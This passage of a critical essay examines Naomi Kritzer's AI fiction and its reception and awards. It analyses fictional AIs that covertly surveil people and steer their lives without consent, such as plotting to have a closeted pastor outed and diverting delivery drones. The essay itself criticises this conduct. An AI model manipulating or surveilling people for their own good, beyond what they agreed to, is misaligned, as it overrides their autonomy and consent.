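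Bob does sleep with a man who recognizes him, but the man persuades Bob to come out to his wife rather than exposing him. By the end Bob has taken the cat and moved to Iowa, where he works at a liberal Methodist church, volunteers at a homeless shelter and is dating a liberal Lutheran.

This too is a good result, but the AI deserves less credit for it than for Stacy's. It planned for somebody to make the decision for Bob. Instead, a stranger talked to him openly, which the AI never tries, and let him decide for himself. If the man had been less kind, Bob could have lost his marriage and his job in one afternoon with no time to prepare, and some people in that position kill themselves.

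The research doesn't support the plan either. Most men who are out chose when and whom to tell, and many waited until it was safe, so their being happier on average is little evidence of what happens to a man whom somebody outs against his will. The AI also considers only Bob. It gives no sign of having asked how the discovery would affect his wife, and it uses the men on Craigslist as tools, much as Sterling's network uses the tourist with the aftershave.

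Bob condemns others for what he does himself, and his sermons hurt people, so there is a case for exposing him to protect his congregation. But the AI mainly thinks of the exposure as a kindness to Bob, and the harm he does to others doesn't make it one.

The AI fails to help Bethany. She seems to be depressed, her boyfriend isn't much help, and she isn't paying her bills. When her family won't support her, she sets up a fundraising page, then spends the donations from strangers on a shoe-shopping spree. This baffles the AI, partly because the shoes apparently hurt her feet. She ignores its repeated attempts to steer her towards therapy.

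The AI complains that if she would "just let me run her life for a week", it would get her a therapist, pay her bills and sort out her closet. The line is funny but also alarming, because the AI's nudges have failed and it now wants to take over. The word "let" suggests that it understands it would need her permission, but she can't give or refuse permission because she doesn't know anyone is asking.

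Jessica King's *Kindness Constructed in Technology* briefly compares the story with one by Annalee Newitz about a helpful public-health robot. King attributes Bethany's failure to learned helplessness, a psychological term for when people or animals stop trying after repeated failures they couldn't control. The term doesn't fit Bethany very well, since she is active enough to set up an appeal and collect the money. Spicer's explanation is that people often cling to what makes them unhappy and even enjoy it. Bethany may also just want the shoes more than the AI thinks she should. The AI can see everything she buys but can't tell which explanation is right, and talking to her might have helped.

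Spicer reads the ending as a retreat. The AI finds its efforts too unreliable and resigns itself to opening a dating site, where users give it cat pictures in exchange for its help. It still looks through people's social media and bank accounts without permission, treating them all as having signed up.

The dating site is still an improvement in one respect, because its users have asked for help in meeting someone and the AI is finally answering a request. They can turn down a match, and a bad date generally does less damage than a public outing. However, they don't know who is matching them or how much it has read, so they have consented to the introduction but not the surveillance. Running a dating site also brings the AI closer to the story it admires, in which a network introduces Tsuyoshi to his wife and he stays grateful.

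### Friend or meddler

Many readers liked the narrator. Skiffy and Fanty's *Short and Sublime* (2015) called the story optimistic science fiction about a benevolent search engine and humans "too hapless to help themselves". Andrea Johnson (2018), in *Interview with Author Naomi Kritzer*, counted "AIs that help me be a better human" among the genre's pleasures. The narrator is easy to like because it has seen everything about you, including what you hide from your friends, and mainly concludes that you should take better care of yourself, for example by getting your teeth cleaned.

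Steffen enjoyed it for similar reasons and found the AI easy to root for, but it also made him think about real search engines. He points out that their results are never neutral, because somebody's algorithm ranks them, and changing that algorithm changes the online world people see. Even without a conscious machine, a company could promote and bury results for its own ends, and its users would notice no more than Stacy does.

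King views the story more favourably than most. She argues that the narrator fulfils a common fantasy of an AI with just enough awareness to improve people's lives "without terrorizing, manipulating, or harming them". The narrator arguably doesn't terrorize or harm anyone, but Kritzer has told a reporter that it does manipulate people. An author's remark doesn't settle what a story means, but the narrator's plan for Bob supports this one. King also worries that people in such stories come to look helpless without technology to rescue them.

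Lois Tilton, who reviewed the story for *Locus* in January 2015, found it amusing and "lite" but emphasized "how easily good intentions can backfire". The AI's attempt to help Bob comes closest to backfiring, and only the tact of a man the AI doesn't control prevents it. Tilton's reading describes the AI's risks well, though the AI faces few consequences for taking them.

Spicer makes the most developed case against the narrator, drawing on the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Lacan described how patients imagine their analyst as "the subject supposed to know", someone who knows what is wrong with them. He thought a good analyst should avoid this role, and he warned colleagues against "wanting what is good for the patient to too great an extent", because an analyst who already knows the cure stops listening. Kritzer's AI claims to know people better than they know themselves, and it wants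 what is good for them so badly that it will arrange for strangers to recognize them. Spicer suggests the AI may realize it would make a bad therapist, which would explain why it sends Stacy and Bethany to real ones.

He adds that the AI understands little about wanting because its own wants are simple, and cat pictures satisfy them completely. People want things that conflict, or stop wanting something once they get it, and the AI sees this as a fault it could correct.

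This argument is persuasive even if one accepts little of Lacan. The objection to a helper that is sure it knows best holds whether or not people secretly enjoy their suffering, and Bethany's case illustrates it well. Spicer is less convincing when he compares the AI to a therapist who tells clients what they want to hear, because the AI keeps showing people things they would rather not see. Stacy's case also counts against him, since the AI was apparently right about what she needed, though it was no less confident about Bob and Bethany.

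Charlotte Ashley, in *Apex Magazine*, praised the narrator's warm voice and good will but complained about its priorities. It seemed to her improbably centred on the United States for a mind with access to the whole internet, and it ignored the world's larger problems. This is a reasonable objection to the AI's claim to be helpful, since an AI that starts with the owners of photogenic cats will mostly reach people with homes, cameras and internet connections. It is a weaker criticism of the story, because a comedy about the difficulty of helping one person would probably not work if it also took on problems like famine.

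Kritzer seems to feel both affection and unease toward the story's AI. When she announced on her website in 2017 that she was turning the story into a novel, she addressed the news to fans of "pushy, nosy, cat-loving AIs".

### The 2016 awards

"Cat Pictures Please" won the 2016 Hugo and Locus Awards for best short story and was a finalist for the Nebula. It almost missed the Hugo ballot. A campaign called the Rabid Puppies had urged its followers to nominate a set list of works. Nominations are normally spread over hundreds of stories, so a fairly small group voting together was able to take all five places in the category. Thomas A. Mays did not want to be nominated that way and withdrew his story "The Commuter", and Kritzer's story took its place. When a reader commented on Steffen's review that Kritzer's story proved how low the Hugos had sunk, Steffen asked whether that judgment included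 the works that "voting collusion" had put on the ballot.

Kritzer therefore faced a weaker field than Hugo winners normally do, and many voters were glad to support a story the campaign hadn't chosen. The other two results are better evidence of how much people liked the story, because the readers of *Locus* and the members of SFWA picked it out without a slate to vote against.

Kritzer sat one seat away from George R. R. Martin at the Hugo ceremony in Kansas City that August, and she told MPR News that she didn't ask him when his next book was coming. The notes to Eating the Fantastic's *Episode 269* (2025) mention her surprise at how the story went viral. Fairwood Press made it the title story of a seventeen-story collection in 2017, and *Locus* later wrote that a renaissance in her career began with its publication.

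## The CatNet novels and a later story about a helpful app

### A publisher's idea

The idea of turning "Cat Pictures Please" into a novel first came from a publisher. Susan Chang, an editor at the young adult publisher Tor Teen, told Reactor in February 2017 that she and her colleagues had loved the story, thought it could become a young adult novel and been thrilled when Kritzer agreed to write one. Before that, Kritzer had spent about a decade unable to sell a book.

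At that stage the AI was named "Alice", and Tor Teen expected the book in late 2018 or early 2019. In September 2018 Kritzer told Johnson that it still had no title and would come out the following August. *Catfishing on CatNet* came out on 19 November 2019, and by then the AI was named CheshireCat and went by "they".

Kritzer told Locus that she had never before written a young adult novel from beginning to end. The Seastead stories amounted to one, but she had written them piece by piece. She found the move to young adult fiction a bigger change than moving between fantasy and science fiction. She had in mind a setting like the one in the opening line of the television series *Max Headroom*, "20 minutes into the future", so the book has self-driving cars and school robots in an otherwise familiar Midwest.

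### CheshireCat and Steph

Kritzer says in *Catfishing on CatNet coming November 19th*, a post on her website, that the AI is the narrator of the short story. The AI, CheshireCat, now runs CatNet, a chat site where animal pictures serve as currency. CheshireCat sorts users into small private groups of people who seem likely to get on. These groups are called Clowders, an old word for a group of cats.

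Steph, who is sixteen, shares the narration. In the opening chapters, her mother wakes her at four in the morning because it is time to leave town again. They are hiding from Steph's father, who went to prison for stalking and probably burned down their house. Each new town has to be at least 250 miles from the last and twenty miles from an interstate highway. Steph has attended seven high schools and has transcripts from four. The only friends she keeps are the ones in her Clowder, who know her as LittleBrownBat.

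CheshireCat introduces themselves much as the earlier narrator did, by listing what they know about you. They know where you are even if you have turned off your phone's location data, but are too polite to mention it. They can see through baby monitors and listen through smart speakers, and they once spent a week analysing the world's washing machines. But CheshireCat admits from the start that they don't entirely understand people, something the earlier narrator learned mainly from failing with Bethany. The chapter ends, "Sometimes I wish somebody knew me." Spicer had argued that the earlier AI understood little about wanting because cat pictures satisfied it completely, but in the novel cat pictures are no longer enough.

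CheshireCat has also learned to ask questions. In the first Clowder scene they ask a friend called Firestar what is worrying them about eleventh grade, then ask Steph whether she is nervous about her new school. Steph answers that she is used to it, but tells the reader that this is a lie. Asking may not get an honest answer, at least between people with secrets, and CheshireCat has a large secret too, since they are pretending to be another teenager in this Clowder.

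"Catfishing" usually means luring someone into a relationship with a false identity. Ellen Cheeseman-Meyer, who reviewed the book in *The Internet Is Watching You, and It Really Wants to Help* (2019), points out that nobody in it fakes a romance. The title still fits CheshireCat fairly well in a looser sense, because their closest friends don't know who CheshireCat is.

### Parcels, robots and a microphone

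The narrator of the short story could do little except rearrange what people saw on a screen. CheshireCat can reach anything with a network connection, and sometimes uses that access to nudge people as the earlier narrator did. According to Worlds Without End's review of *Catfishing on CatNet*, CheshireCat delivers a load of books about quitting a job to one woman, along with guidebooks to a city where her friend happens to be hiring. Hardly anyone would put such a parcel down to luck, as Stacy could with a search result. The woman can tell that somebody knows about her job and her friend but has no way of finding out who, which many people would find frightening.

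CheshireCat's behavior is uncomfortably close to that of the villain, Steph's father, Michael, who also gathers information about people without their knowledge. Unlike Michael, CheshireCat means well, but the people they watch can't check the motives of either.

Kritzer told Johnson that one of her favourite scenes involves a robot that teaches sex education at Steph's school. The school uses the robot partly because it can control exactly what students are told. Steph hacks it so that CheshireCat can teach the class instead, and the students get accurate information. This is easier to defend as consensual than most of what CheshireCat does, because Steph wants it done and does the hacking herself, though the school never agreed to it. Later in the interview, Kritzer urged readers who want accurate sex education to elect school board members who will stand up for it, which is a slower but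 open way to get the same result.

CheshireCat's help also goes wrong in ways that search results couldn't. Kit Harding writes in Green Man Review's *Naomi Kritzer's Catfishing on CatNet* that CheshireCat diverts a shipping drone to bring Steph and her new friends the materials for a prank, and it backfires unexpectedly. Steph and CheshireCat both depend on going unnoticed for their safety, so neither can easily call for help when a plan fails.

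In the darkest case, CheshireCat spies on Michael through the devices in his home and realizes that they are hearing him beat his partner. Harding notes that even if CheshireCat could summon the police, the beating would be over before anyone arrived. Hardly anyone would say that CheshireCat needed the woman's permission to get help, but CheshireCat had been eavesdropping on her too, and it did her no good when it might have mattered. CheshireCat can only use what they have learned to protect their friends.

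The blogger owlmoose (2020) compares CheshireCat with the Machine, a surveillance AI in the television series *Person of Interest*, because both come to care about particular people. CheshireCat has a favourite Clowder and takes growing risks for Steph. People expect favouritism from a friend, but it is more worrying when that friend can read everybody's email.

Eventually CheshireCat tells Steph what they are. This changes more than any of the deliveries, because she can now accept or refuse their help. Somebody then shuts CheshireCat down over safety concerns, and Steph and her friends, online and off, have to rescue them. Unlike Stacy and Bob, who never had the choice, Steph and her friends know whom they are rescuing and have decided that they want CheshireCat back.

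### Reviews and prizes

*Kirkus Reviews* and *Publishers Weekly* both gave the book starred reviews, and the *New York Times Book Review* made it an editors' choice. Cheeseman-Meyer had read her advance copy six times by the week before publication and called it "the literary equivalent of a weighted blanket". Harding thought "the road to hell is paved with good intentions" could serve as the subtitle, but still found the book kind, since everyone except the villain is trying. One reader, in Alpennia's *Book Review* (2021), gave up partway through because the online culture felt both alien and over-explained.

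*St. Paul writer wins Edgar Award for her YA book* (Hertzel, 2020) reports that Kritzer learned on a Tuesday night in April 2020 that the novel had won a Minnesota Book Award, and the next day that it had won the Edgar for young adult fiction. It won the Lodestar later that year. Tor Publishing Group's *Catfishing on CatNet* also lists it as a finalist for the Andre Norton Award. The novel suits the Edgar, an unusual award for a science fiction writer, because even without the AI it has a stalker, a family in hiding and a mystery about what the stalker did.

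### A second AI

*Chaos on CatNet*, published in April 2021, starts shortly afterwards. Michael is in jail, and Steph and her mother have settled in Minneapolis. In the excerpt on Macmillan's page for the novel, CheshireCat opens the book by saying that having friends who know what they are is "even better than cat pictures".

At her new school Steph meets Nell, who becomes a third narrator. Nell grew up in a Christian cult that expects the end of the world. Her mother has disappeared, and she now lives with her father, his second wife and their girlfriends. Another student recruits both girls to a phone game called Mischief Elves, which awards points for real-world pranks. According to Hidden in Pages' *Review* (2025), Nell notices that the game looks like an app her cult uses, and CheshireCat suspects that a second AI may be involved because the game collects so much information. While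 searching for Nell's missing girlfriend, the girls discover that someone is using games and social media to provoke violence.

The cult's app gives Nell quests, which are optional, and missions, which are supposed to be mandatory. A quest can earn her several levels at once and sometimes the right to ask an elder a question. She doesn't know what any of it is for, which recalls the tourist with the aftershave in Sterling's "Maneki Neko". The Mischief Elves players have at least chosen to play, a kind of consent Stacy never gave. But they agree to one prank at a time, and nobody has told them what the pranks accomplish together.

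Hugo Book Club Blog's *Logging Back In To CatNet* (2021) described the novel as showing the opposite of CheshireCat's kindness. The reviewer admired how Kritzer connected these techniques to destructive religion and to groups like QAnon, the American conspiracy movement, and saw a parallel with the attack on the US Capitol that January, though Kritzer had drafted the book in 2019. The reviewer also complained that a robot army vanishes from the plot without explanation and that the ending is too convenient. Kirkus Reviews' *Chaos on CatNet* instead called the book a tightly plotted thriller. The novel was a finalist for the Lodestar and Locus awards but won neither.

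### Rewriting Minneapolis

In February 2020 Kritzer received her editor's letter asking for changes, with the revision due around 1 June. When the pandemic arrived, she spent her days staring at social media. She made herself start the revision in the second half of April, about when she won the Edgar and the Minnesota award, and found the work extremely slow. In late May, the week a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis, she was near the end and had reached a section with riots in that city.

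Kritzer told Kourbeti that when she wrote to say the revision would be late, her editor asked whether she was safe. She answered that the nearest fires were about a mile away, which reassured the editor less than it did Kritzer. A friend who lived closer to the fires sent her children to stay with Kritzer because she feared that if their house caught fire, the children would refuse to leave without the pets.

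Some of the difficulty was practical. The novel is set in 2030 and includes a bus ride down Lake Street, where many of the fires were, so Kritzer had to guess what would be standing there ten years later. After Morehouse advised her to write the Minneapolis she wanted to see, she put a park called Floyd Plaza on the site of the police department's Third Precinct and gave Uncle Hugo's, the burned bookstore, a two-storey building with an aluminium rocket on the front. She also reconsidered how the city would police itself, and the Hugo Book Club Blog reviewer considered the result a highlight of the book.

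Kritzer read the bus scene for Streets.mn's *Writing About Place With Naomi Kritzer* (2025), a podcast about transport and land use. Neither girl has ridden a bus before. Steph is following an app on her phone and jumps up at Floyd Plaza, but they want Floyd Avenue. An elderly man who has lived in the city for 43 years tells them to sit down and invites them to sit by him because he is getting off at the same stop. He is the book's simplest example of a good helper, because he is a better guide to the street than the app, and the girls can see who he is and can say no to him.

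Other places needed fewer changes. The villain's lair is Can Can Wonderland, a real indoor amusement park in a former can factory in St. Paul. In an essay for Tor Teen, Kritzer wrote that she had added the roller coaster and the robot staff, and that she was pretty sure the owners weren't supervillains, though she hadn't checked.

### "Better Living Through Algorithms"

Two years later Kritzer published "Better Living Through Algorithms" (2023), a story about people who invite an AI into their lives. It appeared in the two-hundredth issue of *Clarkesworld* and won the 2024 Hugo for best short story. Linnea, an office worker, lets an app called Abelique run her life for months, something the AI narrator of "Cat Pictures Please" had wished Bethany would let it do for a week.

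Her boss, Keith, presses everyone to install the app, so her choice isn't entirely voluntary. When it asks about her goals, she ticks the boxes for productivity to please him. Abelique wipes her answers and asks again, explaining that her use is private and for her own benefit. It also offers to send Keith a report that will make her look like "an obedient little worker bee". She then admits that she once wanted to learn to draw. The app has noticed that her consent was not free and given her a second chance, which is more than CheshireCat does for most people. But it could do this only by taking advantage of another flaw in her consent, since she had granted it access to her data without much thought.

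Abelique plans Linnea's meals, sends her to work by bus and has her spend the saved parking money on pencils. It stays out of romance, unlike the earlier AI with its dating site. Because notifications don't get people to go to bed, users phone one another with reminders, and Linnea soon has to make calls as well as take them. Another feature suggests outfits based on a video of a user's closet, but the outfits are actually picked by other users who are good at clothes. Kritzer told Streets.mn that if a fantasy character has a hot bath because servants carried the water, she wants to see the servants. Abelique's conveniences similarly depend on other people's work, though its users take turns doing it.

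The app even tells some people to quit their jobs, as CheshireCat did with its parcel of books. CheshireCat leaves the woman who received the guidebooks to take the risk herself, but Abelique pays people's bills until they find new work, using small sums it collects by rounding up its users' purchases. Its users have also signed up to receive its advice.

The app does worse on openness. Nobody knows who runs it, and people online suggest Apple, the Illuminati and a chain of mattress shops. Employers who had recommended it turn against it, probably because it keeps sending staff home on time. Hostile news stories follow, and users start meeting in person in case they lose the app. Then Linnea's friend Margo, a freelance journalist, reveals that an AI runs Abelique. A university laboratory in Philadelphia built it, told it to make people happier and watched what happened. A former graduate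 student insists that the researchers only ever compared two good things and never tried to make anyone unhappy. This is a weak defence, because Linnea agreed to use an app that planned her dinners but was never asked to join an experiment, and American universities normally need consent for that.

The app is not shut down, and interest in it surges after Margo's articles. Knowing how it works spoils some of its magic for Linnea, but people who join to sell things do more damage. Promoters of meal-replacement shakes intrude on the food discussions, and one morning Linnea's wake-up call is a recorded advertisement. She begins ignoring the calls and goes back to watching television. Leaving is easy because the app requires less of people who use it less. CheshireCat, by contrast, can watch people who have never heard of CatNet and have no app to uninstall.

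People have less control over CheshireCat than over Abelique's AI. CheshireCat answers to almost nobody, which is alarming, but they look after CatNet because their friends are there. The Abelique team can in principle change or stop its AI, but in the story they seem mainly to be collecting results while the spam gets worse. Users have no say in either system. CatNet's users depend on CheshireCat's good character, and Abelique's users depend on the researchers' interest.

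Months later, someone from the art group texts Linnea to suggest painting in the park. Linnea asks whether the app prompted the invitation, and it didn't. They find four others already sketching by a fountain, and Linnea lends a brush to a stranger with crayons who worries she has intruded on a club. Silverwolf, in *Clarkesworld #200, May 2023*, writes that the program changes society even as its use declines. That is a generous reading of a small gathering, but the people there came because they wanted to, without the AI's prompting.

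### Real chatbots and a moving future

*Clarkesworld* was in the news that spring because of a flood of AI-generated submissions, and Short SF Reviews' *Better Living Through Algorithms by Naomi Kritzer* (2023) welcomed a story that proposed a more constructive use of the technology. In Women Write About Comics' *How Naomi Kritzer's Science Fiction Strips Away Cyberspace*, Doris V. Sutherland called the story a retort to an age of machine-made "slop". Sutherland pointed to the artists' watercolours and pastels, but acknowledged that the story never mentions ChatGPT directly.

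This is Sutherland's interpretation, and Kritzer herself seems to have said very little in public about real AI. Her clearest remark came on the Streets.mn podcast of 1 July 2025, while she was telling new writers why their own stories matter. She said there are many things ChatGPT can't do, and one of them "is speak in your voice". She did not say whether magazines should accept machine-written fiction or how well a chatbot might write in a voice of its own.

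She has also talked about how quickly near-future fiction dates. In May 2025 she told Kourbeti about rereading a novel from the early 1990s, which she declined to name, that is set about thirty years from now and has no mobile phones. Fiction can also date when an expected invention doesn't arrive. She told Streets.mn, when discussing *Chaos on CatNet*, that half the time to 2030 had passed and the world didn't have nearly enough robots. She told Kourbeti that everyone had been sure of self-driving cars a decade earlier, but they were still uncommon and not very safe.
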